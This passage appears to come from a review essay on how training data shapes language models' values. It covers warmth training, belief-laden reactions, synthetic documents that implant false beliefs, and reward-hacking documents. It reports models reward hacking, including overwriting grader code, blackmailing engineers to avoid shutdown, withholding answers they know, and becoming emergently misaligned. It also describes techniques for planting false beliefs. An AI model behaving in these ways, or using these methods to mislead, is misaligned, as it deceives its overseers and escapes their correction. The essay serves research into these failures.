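| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 96% | 40% | 61% |
| Warm replies | 52% | 56% | 49% | 36% |
| Blunt users, original replies | 18% | 22% | 36% | 32% |
| Blunt users, warm and calming replies | 42% | 28% | 41% | 27% |

Training on warm replies alone made two models more compliant with harmful prompts and two less. Adding blunt users and calming replies to the training data lowered compliance in all four models compared with warm replies alone, but only Llama's reduction was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a second set of harmful prompts, the combined method did better than warm replies alone in three models but worse in Qwen, which complied with 38% of the prompts compared with 32%. When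 Cheung and Yang repeated the training on mental health conversations, the combined method did better in all four models on both tests.

The calming replies differ in more than tone, because their rewriting prompt also included instructions to refuse harmful requests and avoid sycophantic agreement. The original replies to blunt users avoid this problem and gave the lowest rates in three of the four models. However, no control combined the original users with the original replies, so the bluntness may not have caused the drop. These models also gained little or no warmth.

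The scoring is also a problem because it counted a response as harmful if it lacked stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". When asked for torture methods, the model trained with the combined method used such a phrase but hardly refused. It said it was really sorry but didn't quite understand, and offered to help if the user explained.

In all four models Cheung and Yang measured, the internal directions for warmth and compliance overlapped less after ordinary warmth training than before. In Llama, the overlap fell from 0.85 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the combined method produced almost the same figure. Cheung and Yang suspect that the two directions are similar and that ordinary warmth training makes them more so, but these measurements don't support the second claim.

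The study measured compliance with harmful requests, not factual errors or false beliefs. It is still unknown whether a model trained on warm answers to blunt users would correct a sad user's mistake.

### Training one value changes others

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 15 values, including empathy, honesty, humour and deception. For each value, they took existing pairs of replies in which only one expressed the value, and trained the model to prefer that one. They also named the value in the system prompt.

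Models trained on one value also expressed others. Those trained for creativity expressed innovation, and those trained for justice expressed fairness, although the two values in each pair are nearly the same. Models refused harmful requests more often after training on empathy, honesty or legality, and less often after training on violence or deception. Refusals fell most after training on creativity.

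The models became more empathetic and validating towards users whichever of the 15 values they were given, which the researchers describe as greater sycophancy. Those values include deception and violence as well as empathy, so the cause is probably something the 15 datasets or prompts share. Training on randomly chosen pairs from the same data would help identify the cause. The prompt may matter more than the training. In models already trained for chat, the additional training alone raised the share of answers expressing the target value from about 3% to 4%, whereas the prompt alone raised it to between 16% and 54%.

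Arora and colleagues also measured validating language rather than agreement with false beliefs, and a model can show more of one without showing more of the other. Chat models trained for honesty used more validating language but scored higher on the test of common misconceptions.

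## Everyday reactions written from an unstated belief

The warmth experiments changed the tone of a chatbot's replies and tried to keep the facts the same. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied what the speaker believes about themselves. They trained models only on brief first-person reactions to ordinary events, such as a late bus, from a speaker who seems to hold the belief but hardly ever mentions it. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also answered other kinds of question as such a person would, and more often said "I don't know" to questions they could answer correctly.

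"I am incapable" is a belief about oneself, not a value, but it affects choices such as whether to risk an answer or ask for what one needs. A model could pick up a value from text in the same way.

### One belief behind many reactions

The idea comes from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose cognitive model is the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck proposed that people have core beliefs about themselves, and that each belief shows up at several levels. Someone who feels incapable has discouraging thoughts when something goes wrong, and also follows cautious rules, avoids challenges, remembers mistakes and puts success down to luck. Beck called the thoughts that come to mind immediately "automatic thoughts", and Wu and colleagues trained their models only on these.

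The researchers used three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three positive ones (being worthy, lovable or capable). Each belief has its own set of replies to the same 333 prompts, which combine 173 situations with ten ways of asking for an immediate reaction. Words that name a belief appear in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers trained ten open models on each set separately. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

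The test questionnaire contains similar reactions. In one question, you send off a report you worked hard on and get back only "Ok." Someone who feels incapable thinks "Something's wrong with it and he can't be bothered to say." Someone who feels worthless thinks "I've wasted his time on this", and someone who feels unlovable thinks "He's gone cold on me." All three sound about equally glum, but they differ in what the speaker takes the "Ok" to mean.

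Reactions like these include stated claims, for example that something is wrong with the report. The belief itself is unstated, so a reader has to infer it from what the reactions have in common.

### Wording, register or belief

The questionnaire describes 96 everyday situations, twelve for each of eight levels in Beck's model, and offers six replies to each, one per belief. The language model's choice is the reply to which it assigns the highest log-probability per token, so it doesn't generate any text. Nine clinically trained raters, working without the answer key, matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

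Wu and colleagues focused on five levels that the training text was not meant to cover. A model trained on "incapable" reactions could have learned one of three things, and each implies different answers at those levels.

| What the model learned | Expected change at the other levels |
|---|---|
| The wording of the reactions | No consistent direction |
| A gloomy register | "Worthless", "unlovable" and "incapable" replies all gain about equally |
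| The belief | "Incapable" replies gain most |

All ten models shifted towards the belief behind their training text. Averaged over the six beliefs, they chose the matching reply 16.7% of the time before training and between 31% and 41% of the time afterwards, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points. The next table gives the shift at each level, averaged over the ten models.

| Level | What someone who feels incapable might do | Shift |
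|---|---|---|
| Core belief | Describe themselves as still getting their life in order | +25 points |
| Rules for living | Expect any hard task to expose them | +25 points |
| Coping | Decide against applying for a promotion | +14 points |
| Attention and memory | Reread an email and notice the typo | +16 points |
| Explaining events | Put a recent success down to luck | +19 points |

Shifts this consistent are hard to explain if the models learned only wording. The core-belief questions, which are the most direct, produced some of the largest shifts, even though the training text almost never names the belief.

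### How much of the shift is gloom or cheer

If the models had learned only a register, the trained belief would make up a third of the choices that share its valence (whether a belief is positive or negative). It made up between 46% and 52%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers work out roughly like this:

share choosing the trained belief = share choosing its valence × trained belief's share of those

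40% ≈ 77% × 52%

If the model had learned only a generally gloomy or cheerful tone, the 77% would split evenly between three beliefs, and the trained belief would get about 26%. So tone can explain about 9 points of this model's 23-point rise, and the other 14 depend on the particular belief.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well different descriptions of the changes predict what happens in a model left out of the calculation. Valence alone explained 30% of the variation (cross-validated R²), and adding the trained belief raised this to 40%. The coefficient for the trained belief was twice as large as the one for valence (0.36 compared with 0.18), but the belief added less to the variation explained because it applies to only one reply in six.

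Some of the 0.36 may reflect subject matter. Training on "incapable" reactions also made "capable" replies more likely compared with the other positive replies, and the same was true of the other pairs of opposites. The coefficient for this effect was 0.17. The researchers take it as a sign that the changes follow Beck's three domains of worth, connection and competence. A simpler explanation is that training a model on talk about competence raises the probability of all such talk, whether positive or negative. That could account for nearly half of the belief's extra effect, but not the rest, because familiarity with a topic would raise both opposites equally.

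### The same sentences in a different order

In a separate validation of the questionnaire, Wu and colleagues ran a control that separates belief from style much more cleanly. They regrouped the reactions written from the three negative beliefs, either at random or by other features, such as how severe the reaction was. The new sets have the same authors, colloquial English and gloomy tone, but most of them mix all three beliefs. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on five such sets.

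The resulting models chose negative replies 73% of the time, about as often as models trained on a single negative belief. But they favoured no particular negative belief more than chance would predict. This result is hard to explain by style alone, because sorting the sentences by belief hardly changes their style but determines which belief the model learns.

Tone alone had some effect. When the researchers trained the same model on expressions of distress without any judgement about the self, it chose "worthless" replies 25% of the time, up from 10%. It chose "incapable" replies only 20% of the time, compared with 47% after training on "incapable" reactions. Distress therefore pushed the model towards "worthless" replies. The model's free-form answers did not show the same pattern, since judges mostly read them as those of someone who feels incapable. The judges also read the distress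 training text that way, so their labels may partly reflect a bias towards that label.

Training on neutral, unemotional answers to the same situations also had a surprisingly large effect, raising the share of "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 points in three models. This is weak evidence that language models associate a level tone with self-respect, because many of the questionnaire's "worthy" replies are simply matter-of-fact. In one, the speaker rereads an email and notices only that it did its job. Training on "worthy" reactions raised the share by a further 5 to 17 points, which is a fairer measure of what the belief added.

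### Could the model have read the belief off the page?

Wu and colleagues tested whether a few sentences that nearly state the belief caused most of the effect. They rated every training sentence for how easily a reader could infer the belief from it, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on either the easier or the harder half. The harder half produced an overall shift that was 4.3 points smaller, but the shift spread to the other levels in nearly the same proportion to its effect on automatic thoughts. The ratio between the two halves was 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.35. So sentences that make the belief easy to infer increase the overall shift, but the spread doesn't depend on them.

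This is also the main reason to doubt that only stated claims matter. The claims in one speaker's training text are a few hundred remarks about particular buses, bosses and unanswered messages. Few mention the speaker's abilities in general, and none describe how the speaker reacts to a promotion months later. The model's new answers follow from what the remarks have in common. In this way the experiment resembles the one with 90 harmless facts from Hitler's biography, except that the shared source is an attitude whose name the model can't look up.

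The reactions still make claims, because each one interprets an event, and changing the interpretation changes what the text asserts. The experiment shows that a model can generalise from many small claims to a larger unstated one, but not that writing style can convey a belief when the claims stay the same.

Textual overlap explains part of the result. None of the 576 replies in the questionnaire appears word for word in the training text, and only 1.7% share a five-word sequence with it. But replies shifted far more when they resembled the training text more closely than the competing replies did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 39 points for the third of questions where this difference in resemblance was largest, and 15 points for the third where it was smallest. The 15-point shift is still a real effect, but the questions closest to the training text raise the overall average considerably.

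The levels are also more alike than their names suggest. One core-belief question asks what goes through your mind when you're the last to reply in a group chat, and the automatic-thought questions are phrased the same way. When the researchers matched each of the 333 training prompts to the most similar level, only 58 fell under automatic thoughts and 107 under attention and memory. Removing the most similar situations and replies changed the estimates by at most 2.2 points in the six models they checked, so direct resemblance can't explain the whole shift. Still, questions about what you thought and what you noticed are much more closely related than questions about birds and the role of women.

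### Whose reactions they are

Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions, word for word, as the model's own replies in a conversation, as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record (a diary used in therapy), or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table gives the shift, in percentage points, at the five untrained levels.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
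|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well in every format. Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best, yet the worksheet shifted its answers least. So the differences in how much the formats shifted answers don't come from some formats being harder to learn.

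Author inference predicts the result in the top row, because replies in the model's own turn of a conversation are the most direct evidence about the Assistant. Grammatical person doesn't seem to explain the differences, because the first-person thought record had less effect than the third-person reports about Sam. The formats differ in layout as well as in whose reactions they contain, so layout may explain some of the gaps.

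The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the theory. A worksheet example has no particular speaker, yet it produced more than half the effect of the model's own replies.

The researchers also reworded the questionnaire to ask about Sam and about Jordan, a person who never appears in training. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed slightly more in their answers about Sam than in those about themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the opposite. But these two differences together came to only 2 to 4 points, and the answers about Jordan changed almost as much as the rest. Since feeling incapable gives someone no particular reason to think Jordan feels the same, the models seem mostly to have learned a way for anyone to react to events, only weakly tied to one person. GPT-4.1 showed a cruder version of this confusion after training on Hitler's biography, when it identified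 the user as Hitler as readily as it did itself.

The shift also persisted when the researchers gave the model a different role, whereas a belief that belonged only to the Assistant should have faded. They also reproduced part of the shift in an untrained model by adding a single direction, estimated from only the twelve questions on automatic thoughts, to its internal state. These results don't rule out a persona, since a model may store a persona as a direction. But a general push along that direction explains the answers about Jordan more easily than a change in the model's persona does.

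Replacing some of the training replies with neutral ones weakened the model's preference for the trained belief, and replacing them with replies from another belief weakened it more. This is consistent with the model inferring what the speaker believed, since neutral remarks are weak evidence and contrary remarks are evidence against the belief. The same result could occur without any such inference if each sentence shifted the model slightly toward the outlook it reflected.

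### Training compared with a description in the prompt

Describing the belief in a prompt changed replies much less than training on the reactions did, at least in small open models. In the validation study, detailed prompts raised the share of matching replies by 1.4 points on average in five models that the researchers had already trained to answer in the first person, and by 5.3 points in versions without that earlier training. Training on the reactions raised it by about 18 points.

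Training and prompting also seem to work differently. Wu and colleagues checked whether the models simply favoured replies close in meaning to the text they had been given. After adjusting for this similarity, they still found an effect of the belief in nine of ten trained models. When the models were instead given a description in the prompt, the adjustment reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.02. The prompted models were apparently matching replies to the description, while the trained models had picked up something broader.

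Commercial models respond to prompts far more readily. When a prompt stated the belief in a single sentence, four of them expressed it in about half of their free-form answers. Training may therefore have an advantage over prompting only in smaller models.

### What the questionnaire leaves open

A model may prefer one prepared reply to another without tending to say such things itself, so the validation study had the trained models answer in their own words and used three other language models as judges. By the judges' majority vote, 62% of the answers expressed the trained belief and 94% had the right valence. The judges are not very reliable, since they agreed with the answer key on 57% of the questionnaire's replies and often mistook other positive beliefs for "capable".

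The two measures generally agreed on which belief a model had picked up, but not on how strongly. Among the trained models, those with higher questionnaire scores did not tend to express the belief in a larger share of their free-form answers (the correlation was only 0.10). So a 24-point shift in one model and a 19-point shift in another is weak evidence that the first picked up its belief more strongly.

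The models learned some beliefs better than others. Training on "unlovable" reactions raised the share of "unlovable" replies by 9.5 points but raised "worthless" ones by 13.7. Clinical raters also confused these two most often, so the beliefs may be hard to tell apart in a short reply. When asked to explain an event, models with positive beliefs chose the reply that matched their belief 31 points less often if the event was bad than if it was good.

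The results fit Beck's theory partly because the same three domains shaped both the training text and the questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that another theory dividing beliefs about the self in the same way would predict the results equally well. People do not separate the negative beliefs so neatly. In a sample of 515 adults, those who chose replies from one negative belief at one level were almost as likely to choose replies from a different negative belief at another. Each model was trained on text written from a single belief, and no real person's thoughts are likely to be that uniform.

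### Answering "I don't know"

The most useful evidence comes from tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on reactions by someone who feels incapable with models trained on reactions to the same events by someone who feels capable. Before testing, they predicted that the first group would more often decline to answer factual questions. On questions that the models could answer correctly, the first group was about three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know". The difference appeared in all five sets of trained models they tested.

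A model that withholds correct answers is a worse assistant, but a developer who checked only for errors and harmful answers could miss the problem entirely. It isn't general misbehaviour, since the models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the usual test questions for emergent misalignment. It also differs from the damage done by warmth training, which made models give wrong answers more often.

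The ratio compares training on two opposite beliefs, so it combines any increase in doubt from the "incapable" training with any decrease from the "capable" training. A company that wanted to know how either training changes an ordinary model would also need the rate before training.

Wording could also have contributed to the result. In the questionnaire, the "incapable" speaker often complains of not knowing how to do something, such as keep a friendship going or turn down a request. If the training reactions contain many phrases like that, the model would become more likely to begin a sentence with "I don't know", even if it had learned nothing about its abilities. Having the model decline by answering "pass", or removing those phrases from the training text, would separate the two explanations.

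The researchers also predicted that models trained on "worthless" reactions would less often state a need of their own, and this too held in all five sets. This result is harder to explain by a stock phrase, because the training suppressed something the model would otherwise have said, in a task unrelated to the events in the training text.

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) used training text that contained choices instead of reactions. It trained two kinds of model to keep picking the actions that a depressed or paranoid person might pick, without telling the model that it was such a person. The models' next-word probabilities then shifted in a stable way across many contexts. This effect ran in the opposite direction from Wu's, where training on remarks changed the models' choices.

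## Documents that say outright how an AI behaves

Wu and colleagues kept the speaker's belief almost entirely out of their training text. Other researchers write thousands of articles, reports and stories that openly assert something about the world or about an AI, then train a model on them. If models get their values mainly from stated claims, these experiments should show some of the largest effects.

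### Making a model believe something

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts with a description of a world in which some claim is true. A language model writes documents that might exist in that world, such as textbook chapters and news reports. Researchers then train the model under study to predict these documents, much as it learned to predict web pages in pretraining. The documents don't need to contain a user, an assistant or any example of the behaviour that interests the researchers.

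In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used 40,000 documents per claim, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For most claims, the belief also affected tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

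The beliefs were hard to remove. When told in a prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, the model changed its answers only slightly. A model given the claim only in its prompt abandoned it much more easily.

Training was less effective at implanting claims that contradict basic science. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also found a direction in a smaller model's internal states that separated true statements from most of the implanted false ones. It did not separate out the most plausible false claims, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended.

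These are beliefs about facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test beliefs about what is right. Claims about how an AI behaves are a natural thing to test next, because "Claude never cheats" is a factual claim that would also be a value if the model behaved that way.

### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that a broken program passes. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model picks up this habit when it is trained on documents about it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one stating that Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other that Claude never does and cares above all about what the user intended. The documents discuss reward hacking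 but contain no demonstrations of it.

The same model wrote both sets, and words about AI and reward hacking appear in them at similar rates. The comparison therefore controls well for subject matter and hidden traces, and probably for much of the style.

The researchers trained several base models and showed them a few harmless example answers so that they would respond like an assistant. The table shows results for the largest model in one series and for a base model from the Haiku family. "Reward-seeking reasoning" means the model wrote about maximising its reward in a scratchpad it had been told was private.

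| | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The results in the top two rows move in opposite directions depending on what the documents assert, which is good evidence that the claims matter. In the bottom two rows, reward-seeking reasoning increased even after the "never" documents. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents say that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. So a model can also pick up a topic from documents that argue against the behaviour.

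The "always" documents had no such effect on the second-largest model in the series, and the "never" documents didn't help the smallest. Some scoring criteria also concern style. One task counts as hacked if the model describes an artwork in pretentious language without real substance, so a few of the "hacks" are probably just bad writing.

In a stricter test, the models could overwrite the code that graded their Python programs. Haiku attempted this in 0.09% of cases after training on the "always" documents, compared with 0.02% without any documents. Only the model trained on the "always" documents succeeded.

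Realistic chatbot training afterwards removed most of these effects. Test overwriting fell to about zero, and only one of the training methods left deceptive reasoning slightly raised. Small differences in ordinary reward hacking remained, some too small to distinguish from noise. The "never" documents still helped after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, but not after training on example dialogues.

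The documents could have an effect that ordinary tests miss. In a further experiment, models trained on the "always" documents and then on helpful dialogues showed little reward-seeking reasoning. All the models in the experiment learned to cheat in a setting that rewarded it, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The claims had apparently made this reasoning easier to relearn.

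### Pretraining on stories of good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added such documents while training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned action, roughly one the AI's developers would want, and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals.

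For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents, including research papers, news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice. One model was trained on documents in which the AI chooses well, and another on documents in which it chooses badly. These documents made up about 1% of each model's training data. Another 1,503 questions had no documents written for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

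| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good documents have a very large effect that carries over to questions with no documents of their own, while the bad ones have a small effect that doesn't carry over. Picking at random would give 50%, so the bad documents left the model with no overall preference rather than a preference for misbehaving. Web text already describes plenty of treacherous AIs, so another 1% may have added little. Each model was trained only once, because pretraining is expensive, so differences of a few points could be noise.

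All the models then had the same chatbot training, including safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply copied the behaviour described in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already been exposed to it.

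The timing of the good documents made surprisingly little difference. When they were added only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, the misalignment rate after chatbot training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. However, the good documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

### The AI in a document is not its author

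These results are hard to explain by author inference. A report on Claude's reward hacking reads as the work of an analyst, who may well disapprove of the hacking, and novelists who write about treacherous machines aren't usually treacherous themselves. A model that took on the author's values would have become a conscientious researcher, but the models behaved more like the AI in the text.

The persona selection model accounts for these documents better, because a description of Claude can be evidence about Claude, just as Claude's own words can. But the evidence in a description comes from what it claims, so a persona can change without the model imitating anyone's writing style.

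The documents contain more than stated claims. A story about an AI that accepts being shut down demonstrates the behaviour as well as asserting that it happened, so the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* are partly examples. The reward-hacking documents are closer to pure claims, but reports on an AI that always cheats may have an alarmed tone, while reports on one that never cheats may read like advertisements. Counting keywords wouldn't reveal this difference. A fairer test would make the same claim about Claude in an admiring voice and in a worried one.

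The closest existing test concerns facts rather than values. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the model adopted the claims equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened this effect on some tests. Register could explain this, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Making the documents state the claim more directly and consistently helped much more than making them look realistic, which agrees with CaML's advice to assert a position.

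The size of these effects doesn't show that claims are stronger than style, because nobody has compared the two with equal amounts of text. The reward-hacking experiment used about 90 to 150 million tokens and *Alignment Pretraining* used billions, while the experiment with sweary encyclopedia answers used only about 2,000 answers.

### Claims labelled false

Models can come to believe a document's claims even when the document admits to being false, which suggests that they don't take in claims the way people do. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were untrue. The notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. Attributing the documents to "Makebelievistan" didn't weaken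 belief either.

The model could understand the notice. When the researchers asked whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false, but it didn't use this information when learning from them.

A likely explanation is that training rewards the model for predicting the body of each document, and treating the claim as true helps with that whether or not there is a notice at the top. Nothing in the training data rewards the model for learning that the claim holds only below such a notice. For absurd claims, what the model has already learned works against treating them as true.

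A model can learn to tie a belief to a label when the label helps it predict the text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to ten thousand false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model answered as if these facts were true, without mentioning the tag, 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. The tag helped predict the content of each document, whereas the notices were much the same on every document.

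Warnings did work when they were in a system prompt. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats in which the system prompt listed the false facts, labelled them false and told the assistant to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The researchers suspect that the training changed a role the model was playing and left its usual character alone. It may also be that the prompt already contained what the model needed to answer, so there was less to learn. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the longer notices on the documents also summarised the false facts, and the model still treated those facts as true.

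The ignored notices are a problem both for the view that models learn values from style and for the view that they learn them from claims. Even if models do learn values from claims, the statement "this is false" may influence them much less than the thousand words after it. Models seem to be affected more by what a text discusses at length than by what its author would endorse. A company also can't make a harmful passage safe just by adding a warning.

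The result with the notice is a problem for author inference, because the notice is strong evidence about the author. Someone who labels a document as false presumably doesn't believe it, so a model that reasoned carefully about writers would discount the contents. The success of the pretending instruction fits the theory better, because it suggests that the character a model is playing when it learns something matters.

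Some denials do affect a model's behaviour. Training on documents saying that Claude never reward hacks reduced reward hacking, though in those documents the denial runs through the whole text and comes with a positive claim about what Claude does instead. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) also cites work by Mayne and colleagues in which models failed to learn negations in their training data. It would be useful to repeat the reward-hacking experiment with the "always" documents under a notice calling them false, to test whether a denied claim changes behaviour as readily as it changes factual beliefs.

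### One false fact told in two ways

The way a claim is presented can change a model's values even when the claim stays the same. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events. They produced one set of answers with a prompt to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. They produced the other set with a prompt describing a world in which that outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed both prompts before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

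The model learned to assert the false outcome from both sets of answers, but for 11 of the 12 events, the answers from the coherent world caused less misalignment on unrelated questions than the bare assertions did. The researchers also used an internal probe to measure how strongly each model still represented the true outcome. Among the models trained on the bare assertions, those that represented the true outcome more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions.

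Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to this conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true. Author inference gives a similar prediction for a different reason, which is that someone who keeps saying things they know are false probably behaves badly in other ways too.

The coherent world adds claims about consequences, so the experiment doesn't isolate style. It does show that listing a dataset's false claims wouldn't be enough to predict its effect. Safety filters wouldn't help a developer screen the data either, because they flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset. A simple classifier could separate the two sets by their wording, but that wouldn't show which is worse.

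### Giving reasons and giving examples

Most of a chatbot's values come at least partly from examples of good answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares such examples with text that explains the values behind them. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from taking drastic actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these dilemmas.

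| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the second row shows the AI resisting the kind of temptation that appears in the test, but the training helped little. For the third row, the researchers had Claude answer with a prompt that described, for instance, its deep opposition to deception, then removed the prompt before training. In the published samples, the AI mostly gets on with its technical task when it doesn't have the prompt, but when it does, it writes that it is opposed to deception and must work within the rules.

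The advice data is the most persuasive because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it. Misbehaviour was still 19% with an early draft of this data, but fell to about 1% after Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

This is strong evidence that stating values helps, but the rewritten answers may also be more thoughtful, better organised or warmer, because "admirable reasoning" covers manner as well as content. A control could keep the thoughtful manner but have the AI give engineering reasons for its choice instead of ethical ones.

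De la Fuente and Conmy ran a similar experiment with small models. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths answers that put the final result in a box, and the model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set, with no mention of boxes, still raised the rate to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for why. Other filler sentences raised it less. So some of what looks like the effect of a stated reason may have nothing to do with its content.

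The animal-welfare experiment kept the practical advice fixed and varied the reason given for it. One version of the answers cited the animal's suffering, and the other cited ordinary practical considerations. Models trained on the first version showed more concern for animals on new questions. But the LLM judge scored expressed concern, so a model that had learned to mention suffering would score higher even if it gave the same advice. The blackmail tests are better in this respect because they measure what the model does.

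Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Documents worked better than chats containing the same information for teaching a model what the constitution says, but their advantage was less clear on open questions about values. The improvement from the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, though this wasn't a hard test because that training also aimed at harmless behaviour.

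De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that had learned to treat its own survival as unimportant and trained it further on unrelated, harmless general data. This could erase the new behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better if the model had first been trained on documents about the underlying philosophy, or if the original training had included some of the model's own ordinary answers.

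A model can also learn what Claude is like without fully applying it to itself. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a test story when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Claims about a named character seem to help most when the model takes itself to be that character.

### One character throughout pretraining

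Synthetic persona pretraining tries to close that gap by adding comments written as the character to the pretraining data. Minder and colleagues selected about 10% of their documents, with half of the text harmful and half benign. Another model inserted a comment into each, judging the preceding text in the first person according to a written constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and add only about half a percent to the data. A special marker precedes each comment and later introduces the Assistant in chats.

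Minder and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They included the comments from the start of pretraining for some models and introduced the same comments only in the final stage for others. All the models then had the same chat training, which also expressed the persona.

The models that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution best. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the others ranked learning and creativity highest. They also chose fewer risky actions in dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Adding the comments late didn't reduce risky choices in those dilemmas, but it did make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

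In the dilemmas, starting early helped by about 4 points in a smaller model with less training and by 19 points in the larger one. This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where late documents worked nearly as well. Those documents described AIs in situations much like the test questions, while the comments judged ordinary web pages. A model may need longer to connect a remark about a web page with what an AI should do when it discovers fraud.

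The comments state values openly, but one model wrote them all in the same voice, and they all follow the same marker. A model trained on them could have learned its values from the judgements, the voice or the consistency of the character, and the published comparisons don't separate these. A good first test would be to have several models write the same judgements in very different styles. If a model trained on those comments learned the values just as well, it wouldn't have needed a recognisable voice to learn them.

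## Insecure code, with and without an innocent purpose

Unlike the comments in synthetic persona pretraining, code rarely states values. Yet training a chatbot to write code with hidden security flaws can lead it to praise Nazis and give dangerous advice. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment. It is relevant to style because researchers have also trained models on the same flawed code with an innocent reason given for writing it. That reason changes neither the code's style nor what it does.

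### Six thousand flawed programs

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding examples. In each, a user who sounds like a beginner asks for something simple, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. The user might well run the code.

The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. When they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. It also expressed admiration for Nazis and gave advice that would hurt anyone who followed it. A copy trained to answer the same coding requests with secure code almost never did any of this.

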